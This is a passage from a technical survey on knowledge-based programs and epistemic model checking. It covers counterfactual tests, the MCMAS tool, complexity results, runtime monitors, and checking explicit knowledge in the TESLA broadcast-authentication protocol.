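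Synchrony is sufficient but not necessary. Neither agent in the bit-transmission problem has a clock, but Knapp and colleagues note that the program provides witnesses. For example, when S does not know that R has the bit, S cannot rule out the situation at time 0.

A program with no temporal operators can still have two implementations if witnesses are missing. In another example from van der Meyden's slides, a robot has to halt at position 2, 3 or 4. Suppose it starts at 0 and in each round either stays or moves one step right. Its local state is a sensor reading that may be wrong by 1 in either direction. Its program is to halt if it knows it is at 2, 3 or 4.

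| Robot halts when the sensor reads | Why the test agrees with knowledge | Does it always halt? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A reading of 3 means position 2, 3 or 4. A reading of 4 could come from position 5, since the robot may pass the goal without ever reading 3. | no |
| 3, 4 or 5 | At position 4 the robot always gets one of these readings, so it never reaches 5. A reading of 4 means position 3 or 4, and a reading of 5 means position 4. | yes, unless it stops moving forever before it gets such a reading |

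The theorem does not apply to the robot that halts only at 3, because that robot has no clock. At time 3 it may be at position 3 with a reading of 4. It does not know that it has reached the goal, because for all it knows it is at position 5. No run reaches position 5 before time 5, so a robot with a clock could rule that position out. The theorem would then apply, and there would be exactly one implementation.

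### Satisfying a specification

A standard program satisfies a specification if all its runs do. A knowledge-based program satisfies a specification if every run of every system that represents the program does. The robot's program satisfies "the robot halts only at position 2, 3 or 4" because any implementation halts only when the robot knows it is at one of these positions, and whatever an agent knows is true. The program does not satisfy "the robot eventually halts", because one of its implementations can miss the goal. Under this definition, a program with no implementations satisfies every specification, so a designer also has to prove that an implementation exists.

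Some requirements concern the whole system and cannot be checked one run at a time. Halpern's *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* gives the example of a knowledge base that must answer "Yes" to a query φ if it knows φ, "No" if it knows ¬φ, and "I don't know" otherwise. A single run does not show whether an answer was right, because what the knowledge base knows depends on the other runs. Halpern calls such a requirement a knowledge-based specification. Other examples are "do not send unnecessary messages" and "halt as soon as possible".

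### The dispute over monotonicity

Beverly Sanders objected that a knowledge-based program can stop satisfying a property when its initial condition becomes stronger, allowing fewer initial states. This cannot happen to a standard program, because removing initial states only removes runs.

An agent that sees only y runs the program "if K(x = 0) do y := y + 1". If y starts at 0 and x can have any value, the agent never knows that x is 0, so y stays at 0 and the program satisfies "y is never 1". If the initial condition also requires x to be 0, the agent knows this from the start and increases y in every round, so the stronger condition makes the program violate the specification. If the test is ¬K(x = 0), the stronger condition instead makes the program violate "y is eventually 1".

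Halpern replies that "the program satisfies the specification given an initial condition" can mean two things:

- **Satisfaction:** the program meets the specification for every set of initial states in which all the states satisfy the condition.
- **Maximal satisfaction:** the program meets it for the largest such set, which contains all the states that satisfy the condition.

The two definitions agree for standard programs and specifications about individual runs, but not for knowledge-based programs. Sanders used maximal satisfaction. Under the other definition, strengthening the condition cannot break a specification, because every set that satisfies the stronger condition also satisfies the weaker one. The program above fails "y is never 1" under that definition even when the condition is only y = 0, because one of the sets to check is the set in which x is 0.

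Halpern also argues that maximal satisfaction should not be monotonic, because extra information can do harm. In the muddy children puzzle, suppose the father says "Alice is muddy" instead of "at least one of you is muddy". This initial condition is stronger, but Alice now says yes at once whether or not Bob is muddy, so Bob never learns whether he is muddy too. The property "every muddy child eventually knows it" then fails.

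In other cases the lost property was not worth keeping. Halpern describes three processes in a line, where process 1 has to spread the value of a bit. Each process that knows the value sends it to any neighbour, unless it knows that the neighbour already knows the value. Normally process 2 forwards the value to process 3. But if all three processes know at the start that process 3 holds the same bit as process 1, process 2 sends process 3 nothing. The property "process 2 eventually sends process 3 a message" is lost, but all three processes still end up with the right value.

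The reply answers the charge that knowledge-based programs are defective, but it gives the designer more to prove. Under satisfaction, the designer has to check every smaller set of initial states. The muddy children's program then fails the puzzle's usual specification, because one of these sets is the set of states in which Alice is muddy. Under maximal satisfaction, the designer may have to repeat a proof whenever the initial condition changes, as Halpern acknowledges. He advises choosing knowledge tests that guarantee safety in every context, so that the designer only has to show that the agents eventually gain the knowledge they need to act.

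Standard programs have the same problem if the specification mentions knowledge. For example, if x never changes, an agent that observes nothing knows that x is 0 when x must start at 0, but not when x can start with any value.

### Redundant messages and counterfactual tests

On the line where every message takes exactly five rounds, sending the bit once is enough. S should apparently stop as soon as it knows that R will eventually receive the bit:

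if K_S ◇recbit then skip else sendbit.

Halpern and Moses show that this program has no implementation, for much the same reason that "if you know the bit will never be 1, set it to 1" has none. If S is going to send the bit, it knows that R will receive it, so it should not send. If S is never going to send it, R will never receive it, so S should send. The program appeared in a draft of *Reasoning About Knowledge*, and no one noticed the problem for several months.

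S needs to know that R would receive the bit even if S sent nothing now. Let do(S, skip) mean that S does nothing in the next round. The test K_S(do(S, skip) ⇒ ◇recbit) does not work, because an implication with a false premise is true. Whenever S is about to send, do(S, skip) is false, so S knows the implication and, according to the test, should not send.

Halpern and Moses therefore use a counterfactual conditional. The formula φ > ψ is true at a point if ψ is true at the closest points where φ is true. For do(S, skip), these are points with the same past, at which S does nothing in the next round and everyone follows the protocol from then on. Such points may lie outside the protocol's own system, so the model has to include runs in which agents deviate. But then S no longer knows that it follows the protocol. Halpern and Moses solve this by ranking the runs. Runs of the protocol have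 rank 0 and all others have a higher rank. S believes φ, written B_S φ, if φ is true at all the points that S cannot distinguish from the present one and that lie in runs of the lowest available rank. As long as nobody deviates, these beliefs coincide with what S would know in the protocol's own system. The program becomes

if B_S(do(S, skip) > ◇recbit) then skip else sendbit.

One implementation sends the bit only at time 3. If S kept silent at time 3 and then followed this protocol, it would never send anything, so the test is false and S has to send. At every other time, S can keep silent and R still receives the bit from the message sent at time 3, so the test is true. Any other time would work as well as time 3, so the program has many implementations. Halpern and Moses prove that none of them sends more than one message in a run, provided that every message eventually arrives.

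S can avoid sending even that message in some runs if the test is whether R will come to believe the correct value, instead of whether R will receive the bit. When delivery takes at most five rounds, S can send the bit if it is 0 and send nothing if it is 1. R concludes that the bit is 1 if it has received nothing by the deadline.

A line that satisfies only Fair leads to what Halpern and Moses call the procrastinator's paradox. If R sends no acks, S has to send infinitely many copies, but no single copy is necessary, so S could always put off sending until later. A protocol that sends in every round regardless of the past therefore does not implement the program. S can instead follow the rule "send at time 0, and afterwards send only if you sent in the previous round". Every message is then necessary, because if S skipped one round, it would never send again, and R might never receive the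 bit.

Both protocols send a message in every round, and they differ only in what S would do after a deviation that never happens. A counterfactual test therefore measures redundancy relative to the protocol's own rules for recovery. A designer who wants fewer messages still has to decide whether those rules are sensible. Halpern and Moses present their framework as a proof of concept and say that the choice of closest points needs to be tested on more examples.

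### Lower and upper bounds for cyclic programs

Without a clock, a program may have one implementation that the round-by-round construction cannot find. Knapp and colleagues give an example with an agent that cannot observe a variable x, which starts at 0. The agent acts once, and may choose any line whose test is true:

- if K(x ≠ 1) do x := 3
- if K(x ≠ 3) do x := 2
- if true do x := 1

At time 0 the agent does not know that x ≠ 1, because for all it knows x is already 1. But x can be 1 only from time 1, so there is no witness at time 0. Results can also alternate, because agents know less when they can reach more states, and knowing less may enable some actions and disable others.

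Knapp and colleagues adapt a method from languages used to program embedded systems. They keep a lower bound on the program's behaviour, containing what must be possible, and an upper bound, containing what can be possible. A test K φ counts as true if φ is true at every indistinguishable state in the upper bound, and as false if φ is false at some indistinguishable state in the lower bound. Otherwise it stays undecided. An action enters the lower bound when its test counts as true and leaves the upper bound when its test counts as false.

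| Pass | Values x must be able to reach | Values x can reach | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | The last line has no knowledge test. |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | Since x can be 1, the agent does not know that x ≠ 1. |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | Since x cannot be 3, the agent knows that x ≠ 3. |

The lower bound only grows and the upper bound only shrinks, so the process always settles. Every implementation lies between the two bounds. If the bounds meet, there is exactly one implementation. Knapp and colleagues prove that the bounds always meet for synchronous programs. The bounds also meet for the bit-transmission program, which the researchers' tool TEMIC solves in a few milliseconds.

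A program with only the two lines "if K(x ≠ 1) do x := 3" and "if K(x ≠ 3) do x := 1" has two solutions, one in which x can become 1 and one in which it can become 3. Neither test is ever decided, so the lower bound stays at 0 and the upper bound at 0, 1 and 3. De Haan and colleagues had proposed a different method, which starts by assuming that every state is reachable and re-evaluates the tests until a result repeats. It gives every program a meaning, and for this one the result is that x never changes. But if x never changed, the agent would know both x ≠ 1 and x ≠ 3, and both lines would apply. Leaving the program undecided is more informative, because it shows the designer that the tests do not determine the behaviour.

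Bounds can be undecided even when there is only one solution. This happens if we add a third line, "if K(x ≠ 1 ∧ x ≠ 2) do x := 2". If x could not become 1, this line would be contradictory, because x could become 2 only if x could not become 2. The only solution is that x can become 1 and nothing else. Finding it requires assuming an answer and checking whether it leads to a contradiction, which the must/can method never does.

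TEMIC also accepts tests about the future, which the uniqueness theorem excludes. Knapp and colleagues use them to model Java's rules for memory shared by several threads. Compilers may reorder statements, so a thread can appear to read a value before another thread has written it. In the model, a thread may read a value early only if it knows that some execution produces the value without relying on the early read, and if some execution later confirms it. TEMIC gave the expected answers for two similar programs, one that should allow such a read and one that should not.

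## Model checking knowledge and time

A model checker takes a description of a finite system and a formula, and decides whether the formula is true at every initial state. This differs from deciding validity, which concerns every system in a class. If each agent's local state is just its current observation, a model checker can handle knowledge with little extra computation. Perfect recall makes the problem much harder, and if the formula also contains common knowledge, no algorithm solves it in general.

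### Labelling the reachable states

When knowledge depends only on current observations, the truth of a branching-time formula depends only on the global state. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, describe the standard algorithm. It finds the set of states where each subformula is true, starting with the shortest:

1. Start with the initial states and keep adding successors until no new states appear. This gives the reachable states.
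2. For a primitive proposition, look up the states where it is true. Negation takes the complement of a set, and conjunction takes the intersection of two sets.
3. For E◇φ, start with the states where φ is true and keep adding predecessors.
4. For K_i φ, take the reachable states where φ is false and add every reachable state that agent i cannot distinguish from one of them. K_i φ is true at the remaining states.
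5. Report success if the set for the whole formula contains every initial state.

The bit-transmission problem has six reachable states if the model leaves out the environment's record.

| State | S | R | K_R(bit = 0) | K_S K_R(bit = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_1 | 0 | λ | false | false |
| s_2 | 0 | 0 | true | false |
| s_3 | (0, ack) | 0 | true | true |
| t_1 | 1 | λ | false | false |
| t_2 | 1 | 1 | false | false |
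| t_3 | (1, ack) | 1 | false | false |

Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, use this protocol to introduce the model checker of that name. One of their specifications is

A□((recack ∧ bit = 0) ⇒ K_S K_R(bit = 0)).

The algorithm first evaluates bit = 0, which is false at t_1, t_2 and t_3. R is in state λ at both t_1 and s_1, so K_R(bit = 0) is false at s_1. S has the same local state at s_1 and s_2, so K_S K_R(bit = 0) is false at both, leaving s_3 as the only state where it is true. Since recack ∧ bit = 0 is true only at s_3, the implication is true at all six states and the system meets the specification.

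The result depends on excluding unreachable states such as ((0, ack), λ), in which S has an ack although R has received nothing. If the checker included that state, K_S K_R(bit = 0) would be false even at s_3.

For common knowledge, the checker repeats step 4 with all members of the group until nothing changes. To evaluate C_G(bit = 0) for the group of S and R, it starts with t_1, t_2 and t_3 and adds s_1, s_2 and s_3 in successive passes. These are all the states, so C_G(bit = 0) is false everywhere. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi's other specification requires common knowledge of the bit once an ack has arrived, and MCMAS correctly rejects it.

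A model checker evaluates temporal operators using the transitions between states. K_R(bit) is true at s_2, s_3, t_2 and t_3, and E◇K_R(bit) is true at those states and their predecessors, s_1 and t_1. These are all the reachable states, so A□E◇K_R(bit) is true. A◇K_R(bit) is true only if the user adds a fairness constraint, which is a condition that must be true infinitely often, in this case that the line transmits in both directions.

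This algorithm runs in polynomial time if the input lists all the states. But a program with n Boolean variables can have 2^n states, so listing them becomes impossible as n grows.

### Sets of states as decision diagrams

Many model checkers avoid the list by representing a set of states as a Boolean function. Four variables are enough for the example: b is S's bit, a is true once S has an ack, r is true once R has the bit, and v is the value R holds, which is 0 until the bit arrives. The set of reachable states is then

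(¬r ∧ ¬a ∧ ¬v) ∨ (r ∧ (v ⇔ b)).

A decision tree for this function would test every variable in turn, using 15 tests in all. A binary decision diagram merges identical subtrees and omits tests that make no difference. With the order r, a, b, v, it needs only five tests. If r is false, the diagram tests a and then checks that v is 0. If r is true, it tests b and then checks that v equals b. When b is 0, this is also a check that v is 0, so the two cases share one test.

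For a fixed variable order, each Boolean function has exactly one fully reduced diagram. The checker can therefore test whether two sets are equal by comparing their diagrams. It can also compute intersections, complements and predecessors from the diagrams without listing any states.

MCMAS evaluates K_i φ by dropping the variables that agent i cannot see. For K_R(bit = 0), it starts from the states where b is 1, which are t_1, t_2 and t_3. Dropping a and b from these states leaves two combinations of r and v, one with both 0 and one with both 1. The reachable states with these combinations are s_1, t_1, t_2 and t_3, which are the states where the table gives "false". This method avoids building a diagram for the whole indistinguishability relation, which is usually slow.

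The variable order can greatly change a diagram's size. For example, a diagram that represents the condition that n variables keep their values in the next state needs 3n tests if each variable is next to its next-state copy, but more than 2^n if all the variables come before all the copies. MCMAS offers four initial orders and can also reorder variables during a check. On the muddy children puzzle, its default order worked well for up to 100 children, but two of the others were faster for larger groups.

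Lomuscio and Penczek also describe bounded model checking, which translates the search for an error into a propositional formula for a solver. To show that K_i φ is false at a state, the solver searches for a path of at most k steps from an initial state to a state where φ is false and agent i has the same local state. If it finds none, the checker increases k. This method can find short counterexamples without exploring the whole model, but a failed search proves the property only if k is large enough to cover every reachable state.

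### What a user gives MCMAS

MCMAS reads models in its own language, ISPL, which follows the definition of an interpreted system closely. For each agent, the user declares:

- **Variables**, whose values make up the local state. S has "bit" and "ack".
- **Actions**. S can send either bit or do nothing.
- **A protocol**, which gives the actions available in each local state.
- **An evolution function**, which gives the next local state. S's "ack" becomes true if R sends an ack and the environment delivers R's message.

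The environment is a special agent, and the user can make some of its variables visible to other agents. The rest of the file defines the primitive propositions, initial states, fairness constraints, groups and formulas.

Protocols in ISPL test local variables, not knowledge, so MCMAS cannot run a knowledge-based program directly. However, it can check a proposed implementation. For S, the formula is A□(recack ⇔ K_S K_R(bit)), which is true if testing for an ack gives the same result as testing for knowledge. If a formula K_i φ fails, MCMAS can display a reachable state where φ is false that agent i cannot distinguish from the current one.

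A common test case for such tools is the dining cryptographers protocol. Three cryptographers want to learn whether one of them or the US National Security Agency paid for dinner, without revealing which cryptographer paid. Each neighbouring pair shares a coin toss that nobody else sees. Each cryptographer announces whether the two coins she sees match, except that a payer announces the opposite. Because each coin is part of two comparisons, the number of "different" announcements is even if no cryptographer paid and odd if one did. The specification is that, when the number is odd, a cryptographer who did not pay knows that one of the others did, but not which one. Lomuscio and Penczek report that model checkers can verify the protocol for eight or more cryptographers, with about 10^36 states.

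A model-checking result about knowledge accounts only for the information in the agents' local states. In Lomuscio and Penczek's model, a cryptographer's local state records whether her coins match, whether she paid, and whether the number of "different" announcements is odd. A real cryptographer also sees how her coins landed and hears what each person announces. The model has to include this information before the check can show that the protocol keeps the payer anonymous from her.

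Lomuscio and colleagues also report a business application, in which a client orders software and hardware under contracts with penalties. The model has about a million reachable states. Within a few seconds, MCMAS confirmed that as long as the client keeps to its contract, the client knows that either the system works as ordered or third parties will pay a penalty. An extension called MCMAS-X handles explicit knowledge.

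### Tracking what an agent considers possible

MCMAS uses observational semantics. A user can add a record of the last few observations to an agent's local state, but full synchronous perfect recall would need infinitely many local states. The checker can instead track the set of system states that are compatible with the agent's history. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls this a belief set. If the current set is B and the agent's next observation is o, the new set is

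B′ = {q′ : q′ produces observation o and is a successor of some state q in B}.

The agent knows a fact about the current state if the fact is true at every state in the set.

One of Bollig's examples amounts to a machine with a status light, where an observer sees only the light. The machine can have an internal fault at any time. The light stays green when the fault occurs and for one step afterwards, then turns red permanently. The machine's four states are "healthy", "fault", "delay" and "red". At the first observation it is in "healthy" or "fault". From "healthy" it either stays there or moves to "fault", and from "fault" it passes through "delay" to "red".

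| Observations so far | States the machine could be in | Does the observer know that a fault has occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| green | healthy, fault | no |
| green, green | healthy, fault, delay | no |
| green, green, green | healthy, fault, delay | no |
| any of the last two histories, then red | red | yes |

A further green light leaves the third set unchanged, because "delay" can lead only to "red". The observer has infinitely many possible histories, but only three of the 16 subsets of the four states arise here. The checker pairs each state of the machine with the observer's current set. The result is a finite system in which the set shows what the observer knows, so ordinary temporal model checking can be used on it.

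The formula ◇⁻φ means that φ is true now or was true earlier. The machine satisfies □(fault ⇒ ○○K_a ◇⁻fault), so two steps after any fault, the observer a knows that a fault has occurred. While the light is green, the observer also knows that no fault occurred two or more steps ago. Bollig proves that, for any delay D, a single observer learns of every fault within D steps if and only if, on every fault-free run, it always knows that no fault occurred D or more steps ago.

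If we change the machine so that the light can stay green for any finite number of steps after a fault, the observer always learns of the fault eventually, but no fixed D is long enough. If instead the light never turns red, the observer never learns of the fault, and the system satisfies □¬K_a ◇⁻fault. Security researchers call this property opacity and use it to require that an observer never find out that a secret event has occurred.

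Tracking sets of system states is not enough if a formula refers to a past that the states do not record. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, give an example with an agent that sees nothing. In one run p is true at the first step and in another it is not, but both runs are in the same state q after the second step. The set {q} does not record whether p was true, so the checker has to track pairs, one for q where p has been true and one for q where it has not.

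### Why nested knowledge is expensive

Suppose that a second agent b also watches the machine, and the formula is K_b K_a ◇⁻fault. To evaluate it, the checker has to track what b considers possible about both the machine and a's set. Pairing machine states with a's sets gives up to 4 × 16 = 64 pairs. Agent b's set is a set of these pairs, so there are up to 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, possible sets for b. Adding another operator for a in front raises the bound to 2^(2^66). Most of these sets may be unreachable, as in the example with one observer, but no method can avoid this growth in the worst case.

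Van der Meyden and Shilov (1999) proved that model checking linear-time formulas with knowledge is decidable for agents with synchronous perfect recall, but that its complexity is nonelementary, like that of deciding validity.

Repeating the knowledge operator for the same agent adds much less complexity, because agent a's observation history already determines whether K_a φ is true. If nested knowledge operators always refer to the same agent and the formula contains no past operators, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and is as hard as any problem that can. Linear-time model checking without knowledge is also PSPACE-complete.

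Bollig and colleagues prove that adding past operators makes the problem EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory. The lower bound holds even with a single agent and a single knowledge operator. The proof uses the problem of tiling a grid that is 2^m cells wide so that neighbouring tiles have matching colours. A run encodes the grid row by row, so vertical neighbours are 2^m cells apart, and a formula that counted this distance with ○ would be exponentially long.

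The construction therefore adds two marks that the agent cannot see, each of which can be on any cell. At the end of the run, the agent considers every placement possible. A formula of polynomial size then states that the agent knows that if the second mark is on the next cell in the same column as the first, the tiles on the two marked cells match. Past operators identify that next cell by comparing column numbers. Because the knowledge operator covers all placements, the formula checks every vertical pair.

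The formulas for detecting faults and keeping secrets belong to this class because they express that an observer does or does not know about an earlier event. The EXPSPACE bound is set by the hardest formulas in the class, and Bollig notes that the general method is not always the most efficient way to check these properties.

### Common knowledge and fixed points

Van der Meyden and Shilov also showed that adding common knowledge makes the perfect-recall problem undecidable, because common knowledge connects runs through chains of any length. A run can encode one configuration of a computer's memory, cell by cell, and one can choose the agents' observations so that moving from one run to an indistinguishable one represents a step of the computation. A formula with common knowledge then refers to every configuration the computer can reach, so an algorithm that decided all such formulas could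 determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

The epistemic μ-calculus has the same difficulty. This logic adds knowledge to a language in which formulas can be defined as the least or greatest solutions of equations, like the equation for common knowledge in the muddy children puzzle. Bozianu, Dima and Enea (2013), in *Model checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics*, observe that the logic can define common knowledge, which makes its model-checking problem undecidable. They find a decidable fragment in which, roughly, an equation may combine the knowledge of agents a and b only if one of them observes everything the other does.

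The restriction works because it removes the long chains. If a observes everything that b observes, then any two histories that a cannot distinguish also look the same to b. A chain that alternates between a and b therefore leads only to histories that b cannot distinguish from the first, and common knowledge between the two is the same as b's knowledge. Model checking the fragment still has nonelementary complexity.

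### Probabilities and counterfactuals

An agent may need to know how likely a fact is, as well as whether it is certain. van der Meyden and Patra (2015), in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, study systems whose transitions have fixed probabilities and whose agents update their probabilities by conditioning on their observations. With synchronous perfect recall, model checking is undecidable even for very simple formulas about one agent's probability, if they contain temporal operators with unlimited reach, such as "always". Existing tools avoid this by limiting how far into the future a formula can refer.

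Clock semantics is less demanding but presents another obstacle. The probability that such a system is in a given state at time m follows a linear recurrence, in which each value is a fixed combination of earlier ones. Deciding whether that probability ever exactly equals a given value can therefore amount to solving the Skolem problem, which is to decide whether a linear recurrence ever reaches zero. When van der Meyden and Patra wrote, that problem had been open since the 1930s. An agent's own probability is a ratio, because the agent conditions on its current observation. Comparing such ratios requires polynomials in the underlying probabilities, and van der Meyden and Patra prove that model checking is undecidable for a simple class of formulas with such polynomials.

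Counterfactuals are easier to add. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) combines them with linear time and knowledge to specify when an agent can explain an outcome. In its example, a job applicant gets an offer only if her attributes match the recruiter's preferences. One sense of explainability requires every rejected applicant to know of a change to her application that could have led to an offer. The system meets this requirement if applicants can see the recruiter's preferences after the decision, but not if the preferences stay hidden. Finkbeiner and Siber translate the logic into one that compares several runs at once, and so prove that model checking remains decidable.

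### What agents can bring about

Strategic logics describe what agents can achieve as well as what they know. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that group A has a strategy that guarantees φ whatever the other agents do. When agents have imperfect information, their strategies should be uniform, with each agent acting the same way wherever its information is the same. By default, MCMAS lets an agent act differently in states it cannot distinguish, so a lucky guess can count as an ability, but users can require uniform strategies.

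Even a uniform strategy may succeed by luck. Suppose an agent has one attempt to open a safe whose code is either 0 or 1. The code is 0, but the agent does not know this. The strategy "enter 0" is uniform and opens the safe. Under the objective reading of ATL, a strategy only has to succeed from the actual state, so the agent can open the safe. Under the subjective reading, it has to succeed from every state the agent considers possible, and no uniform strategy does.

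Perfect recall makes model checking ATL with imperfect information undecidable, although Bozianu and colleagues point to decidable variants. If strategies depend only on current observations, a finite system has finitely many strategies, so a checker could in principle try them all. In *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) show how much the complexity of model checking with such strategies depends on whether the input lists every state or describes the system compactly with Boolean variables. The compact descriptions are closer to what tools like MCMAS receive.

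| Logic, with memoryless uniform strategies | Every state listed | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to achieve something in one step, objective | P | PSPACE |
| Ability to achieve something in one step, subjective | between NP and Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP |
| ATL | Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP |
| ATL*, which allows any linear-time goal | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| Strategy logic with knowledge | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |

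NEXP contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time if it can guess. P^NEXP contains those that a polynomial-time program can solve by calling a solver for NEXP problems, and Δ₂ᵖ is defined the same way with NP in place of NEXP. AEXP(poly) contains those that can be solved in exponential time with a polynomial number of switches between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy".

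Earlier researchers had classified model checking for ATL and ATL* on compactly described systems as NEXP-complete. He and colleagues correct this to P^NEXP-complete. Guessing a correct strategy shows that one exists, but a formula may also require that none exists, or combine several such conditions. Their algorithm evaluates the strategic subformulas from the inside out and checks, for every state, whether a suitable strategy exists.

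When the description is compact, the two readings of one-step ability also differ in how many actions a strategy may have to specify. Under the objective reading, a group need only choose one action for each member in the actual state, whereas the subjective reading requires a strategy that works in every state that some member considers possible. The other members may have exponentially many different observations in those states, and the strategy needs an action for each observation.

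The next table brings together the results on what agents remember. The first row measures cost by the number of states.

| Logic | What agents remember | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Branching time (CTL), knowledge and common knowledge | current observation | polynomial time |
| Linear time and knowledge | current observation and time | decidable |
| Linear time without past, nested operators for one agent | synchronous perfect recall | PSPACE-complete |
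| Linear time with past, nested operators for one agent | synchronous perfect recall | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Linear time and knowledge, any nesting | synchronous perfect recall | decidable, nonelementary |
| The same with counterfactuals | synchronous perfect recall | decidable |
| Linear time and common knowledge | synchronous perfect recall | undecidable |
| Epistemic μ-calculus | synchronous perfect recall | undecidable, with a decidable fragment |
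| One agent's probability, with unlimited temporal reach | synchronous perfect recall | undecidable |
| ATL with imperfect information | perfect recall | undecidable |

### Monitoring one run

A model checker examines every run before the system starts, whereas a runtime monitor follows one run as it happens and reports what can be concluded from the observations so far. Bollig describes a monitor that gives one of three verdicts on whether the whole run has a property: "true" if the observer knows that it does, "false" if the observer knows that it does not, and "?" otherwise.

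Suppose a system produces the signal p for any number of steps, then either r or e once, and then p forever. A monitor checks the property that e never occurs. As long as the monitor has seen only p, both outcomes are possible, so it outputs "?". When r arrives, it outputs "true", because in this system e can no longer occur. When e arrives, it outputs "false". A model checker would reject the property at once because some runs contain e, but that result doesn't determine whether e occurs in the current run.

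Monitoring can also take much less computation. To monitor the machine with the status light, a program needs to store only the current set of possible states and update it after each new observation of the light. If the machine has n states, this set has at most n members, whereas a model checker may have to explore up to 2^n sets. But the monitor cannot guarantee that it will ever reach a verdict. It would output "?" forever for the machine whose light never turns red. Only an analysis of all runs can show in advance that every fault will eventually become known, so Bollig treats the two methods as complementary.

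Both methods depend on the model. The observer can infer a fault from a red light only because the model contains no run in which a healthy machine shows red. Without a reliable model, the monitor has to treat every sequence of events as possible, so a red light does not establish a fault. If the model includes runs that the real machine cannot produce, a model checker may report a violation that never happens, and a monitor may reach no verdict where a more accurate model would allow one.

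## Checking explicit knowledge in an authentication protocol

MCMAS can check which facts follow from an agent's local state, but not which of them the agent has worked out. This matters in cryptography, where an agent may hold data that determine an answer before it has the key needed to compute it. In *Verification of the TESLA protocol in MCMAS-X*, Lomuscio, Raimondi and Woźna (2007) added awareness sets to the model checker and applied it to TESLA, which relies on releasing keys late.

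### How TESLA delays its keys

TESLA (timed efficient stream loss-tolerant authentication) lets the receivers of a broadcast check that each packet came from the sender. The sender attaches a message authentication code (MAC) to each packet, a tag that depends on the packet and a secret key. Anyone with the key can check the tag but can also forge one, so the sender keeps the key secret until the packet has arrived and releases it in the next packet.

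The protocol also uses a function f that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The value f(k) is a commitment to the key k. It does not reveal k, but a receiver who already has f(k) can recognise k later. Before the broadcast, the receiver R sends the sender S a random number, which S returns in P_0 to show that the session is new.

| Packet | Content | Commitment | Released key | Protection |
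|---|---|---|---|---|
| P_0 | R's random number | f(k_1) | none | S's digital signature |
| P_1 | message t_1 | f(k_2) | none | MAC with k_1 |
| P_2 | message t_2 | f(k_3) | k_1 | MAC with k_2 |

R needs all three packets to authenticate t_1:

1. The signature on P_0 shows that f(k_1) came from S.
2. When P_1 arrives, R can read t_1 but cannot check the MAC, because it does not have k_1.
3. P_2 contains k_1. R applies f to it, compares the result with the commitment in P_0, and then checks the MAC on P_1. If both match, R accepts t_1.

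Only S knew k_1 when P_1 arrived, so nobody else could have produced the MAC. By accepting P_1, R also authenticates the commitment f(k_2), which it can use to check P_2 once P_3 releases k_2.

An attacker who gets P_2 before R has received P_1 learns k_1 and can forge P_1 and all later packets. S and R therefore synchronise their clocks and agree on a fixed schedule. This version is the simplest of TESLA's five variants, and R cannot authenticate anything more once a packet is lost.

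### The model and its awareness sets

The model has three agents: S, R and an intruder I, which controls the channel. The intruder can forward a packet, drop it, or replace it with a forgery. It starts with its own keys and messages, none of which S uses, and it cannot interfere with P_0. R's local state contains up to three recent packets. If R finds that a packet is missing or forged, it moves to a state called "stop" and stays there.

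Lomuscio and Woźna (2006), in *A complete and decidable security-specialised logic*, had already written out this model and checked it by hand. MCMAS-X automates the check. Its input language has an extra section, "Aware", where the user lists the formulas an agent is aware of in each local state. To evaluate A_i φ, the tool finds the states whose list for agent i contains φ. To evaluate X_i φ, it intersects this set with the states where K_i φ is true.

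R's awareness set follows three rules:

- R is aware of "R received m" if its local state contains the packet m.
- R is aware of "R has m" if it has received m, either alone or as part of a packet.
- R is aware of "I faked m" and "I dropped m", for every relevant m, only in the state "stop".

The awareness sets for S and I are always empty, so neither ever knows anything explicitly. Lomuscio and Woźna define a suitable awareness set for an intruder, which contains "I has m" if I can obtain m by splitting or decrypting messages it has, much as in Pucella's deduction rules. They prove that I then explicitly knows that it has m exactly when it can derive m. But neither paper uses this set in the TESLA model, so the model cannot show which messages I can extract.

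Lomuscio and colleagues note that MCMAS-X does not check awareness sets for consistency. A wrong entry cannot make an agent explicitly know something false, because X_i φ still requires K_i φ. But it can make the agent count as explicitly knowing something that the agent has no means of inferring. For example, R's awareness of forgeries depends only on R having stopped, and R's rules do not mention keys or MACs.

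### The operator "may deduce"

The logic has a further operator, D_i φ, which means that agent i may deduce φ:

D_i φ = E(K_i φ U X_i φ).

This is true if, on some continuation, agent i implicitly knows φ until it knows φ explicitly. Since X_i φ implies K_i φ, the agent must already know φ implicitly. The operator describes an agent that has enough information and may later become aware of the answer.

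Suppose I replaces P_1 with a forgery, P′_1. S never sends P′_1 in any run of the model, so R implicitly knows that the packet is forged as soon as it arrives. A real receiver cannot tell until the next packet releases a key. The operator is suited to describing the time between the forged packet's arrival and the key's release.

D_i φ is still a weak requirement because it needs only one suitable continuation, and R might never discover the forgery on the others. Replacing E with A would require R to discover it on every continuation. D_i φ also places no condition on how the agent becomes aware of φ. For example, the monitoring program that had not inferred that the backup was running "may deduce" it if an operator might ask about it, even if the program never carries out the inference.

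### Three properties and what they add

Lomuscio and colleagues checked seven properties. In the three below, has_R(t_i) means that R has the three packets it needs to accept t_i, and sent_i means that S sent all three.

| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| R accepts a message only if S sent it. | has_R(t_i) ⇒ sent_i |
| R accepts a message only if it knows that S sent it. | has_R(t_i) ⇒ K_R sent_i |
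| If I fakes a packet, R can deduce this. | faked_I(P_i) ⇒ D_R faked_I(P_i) |

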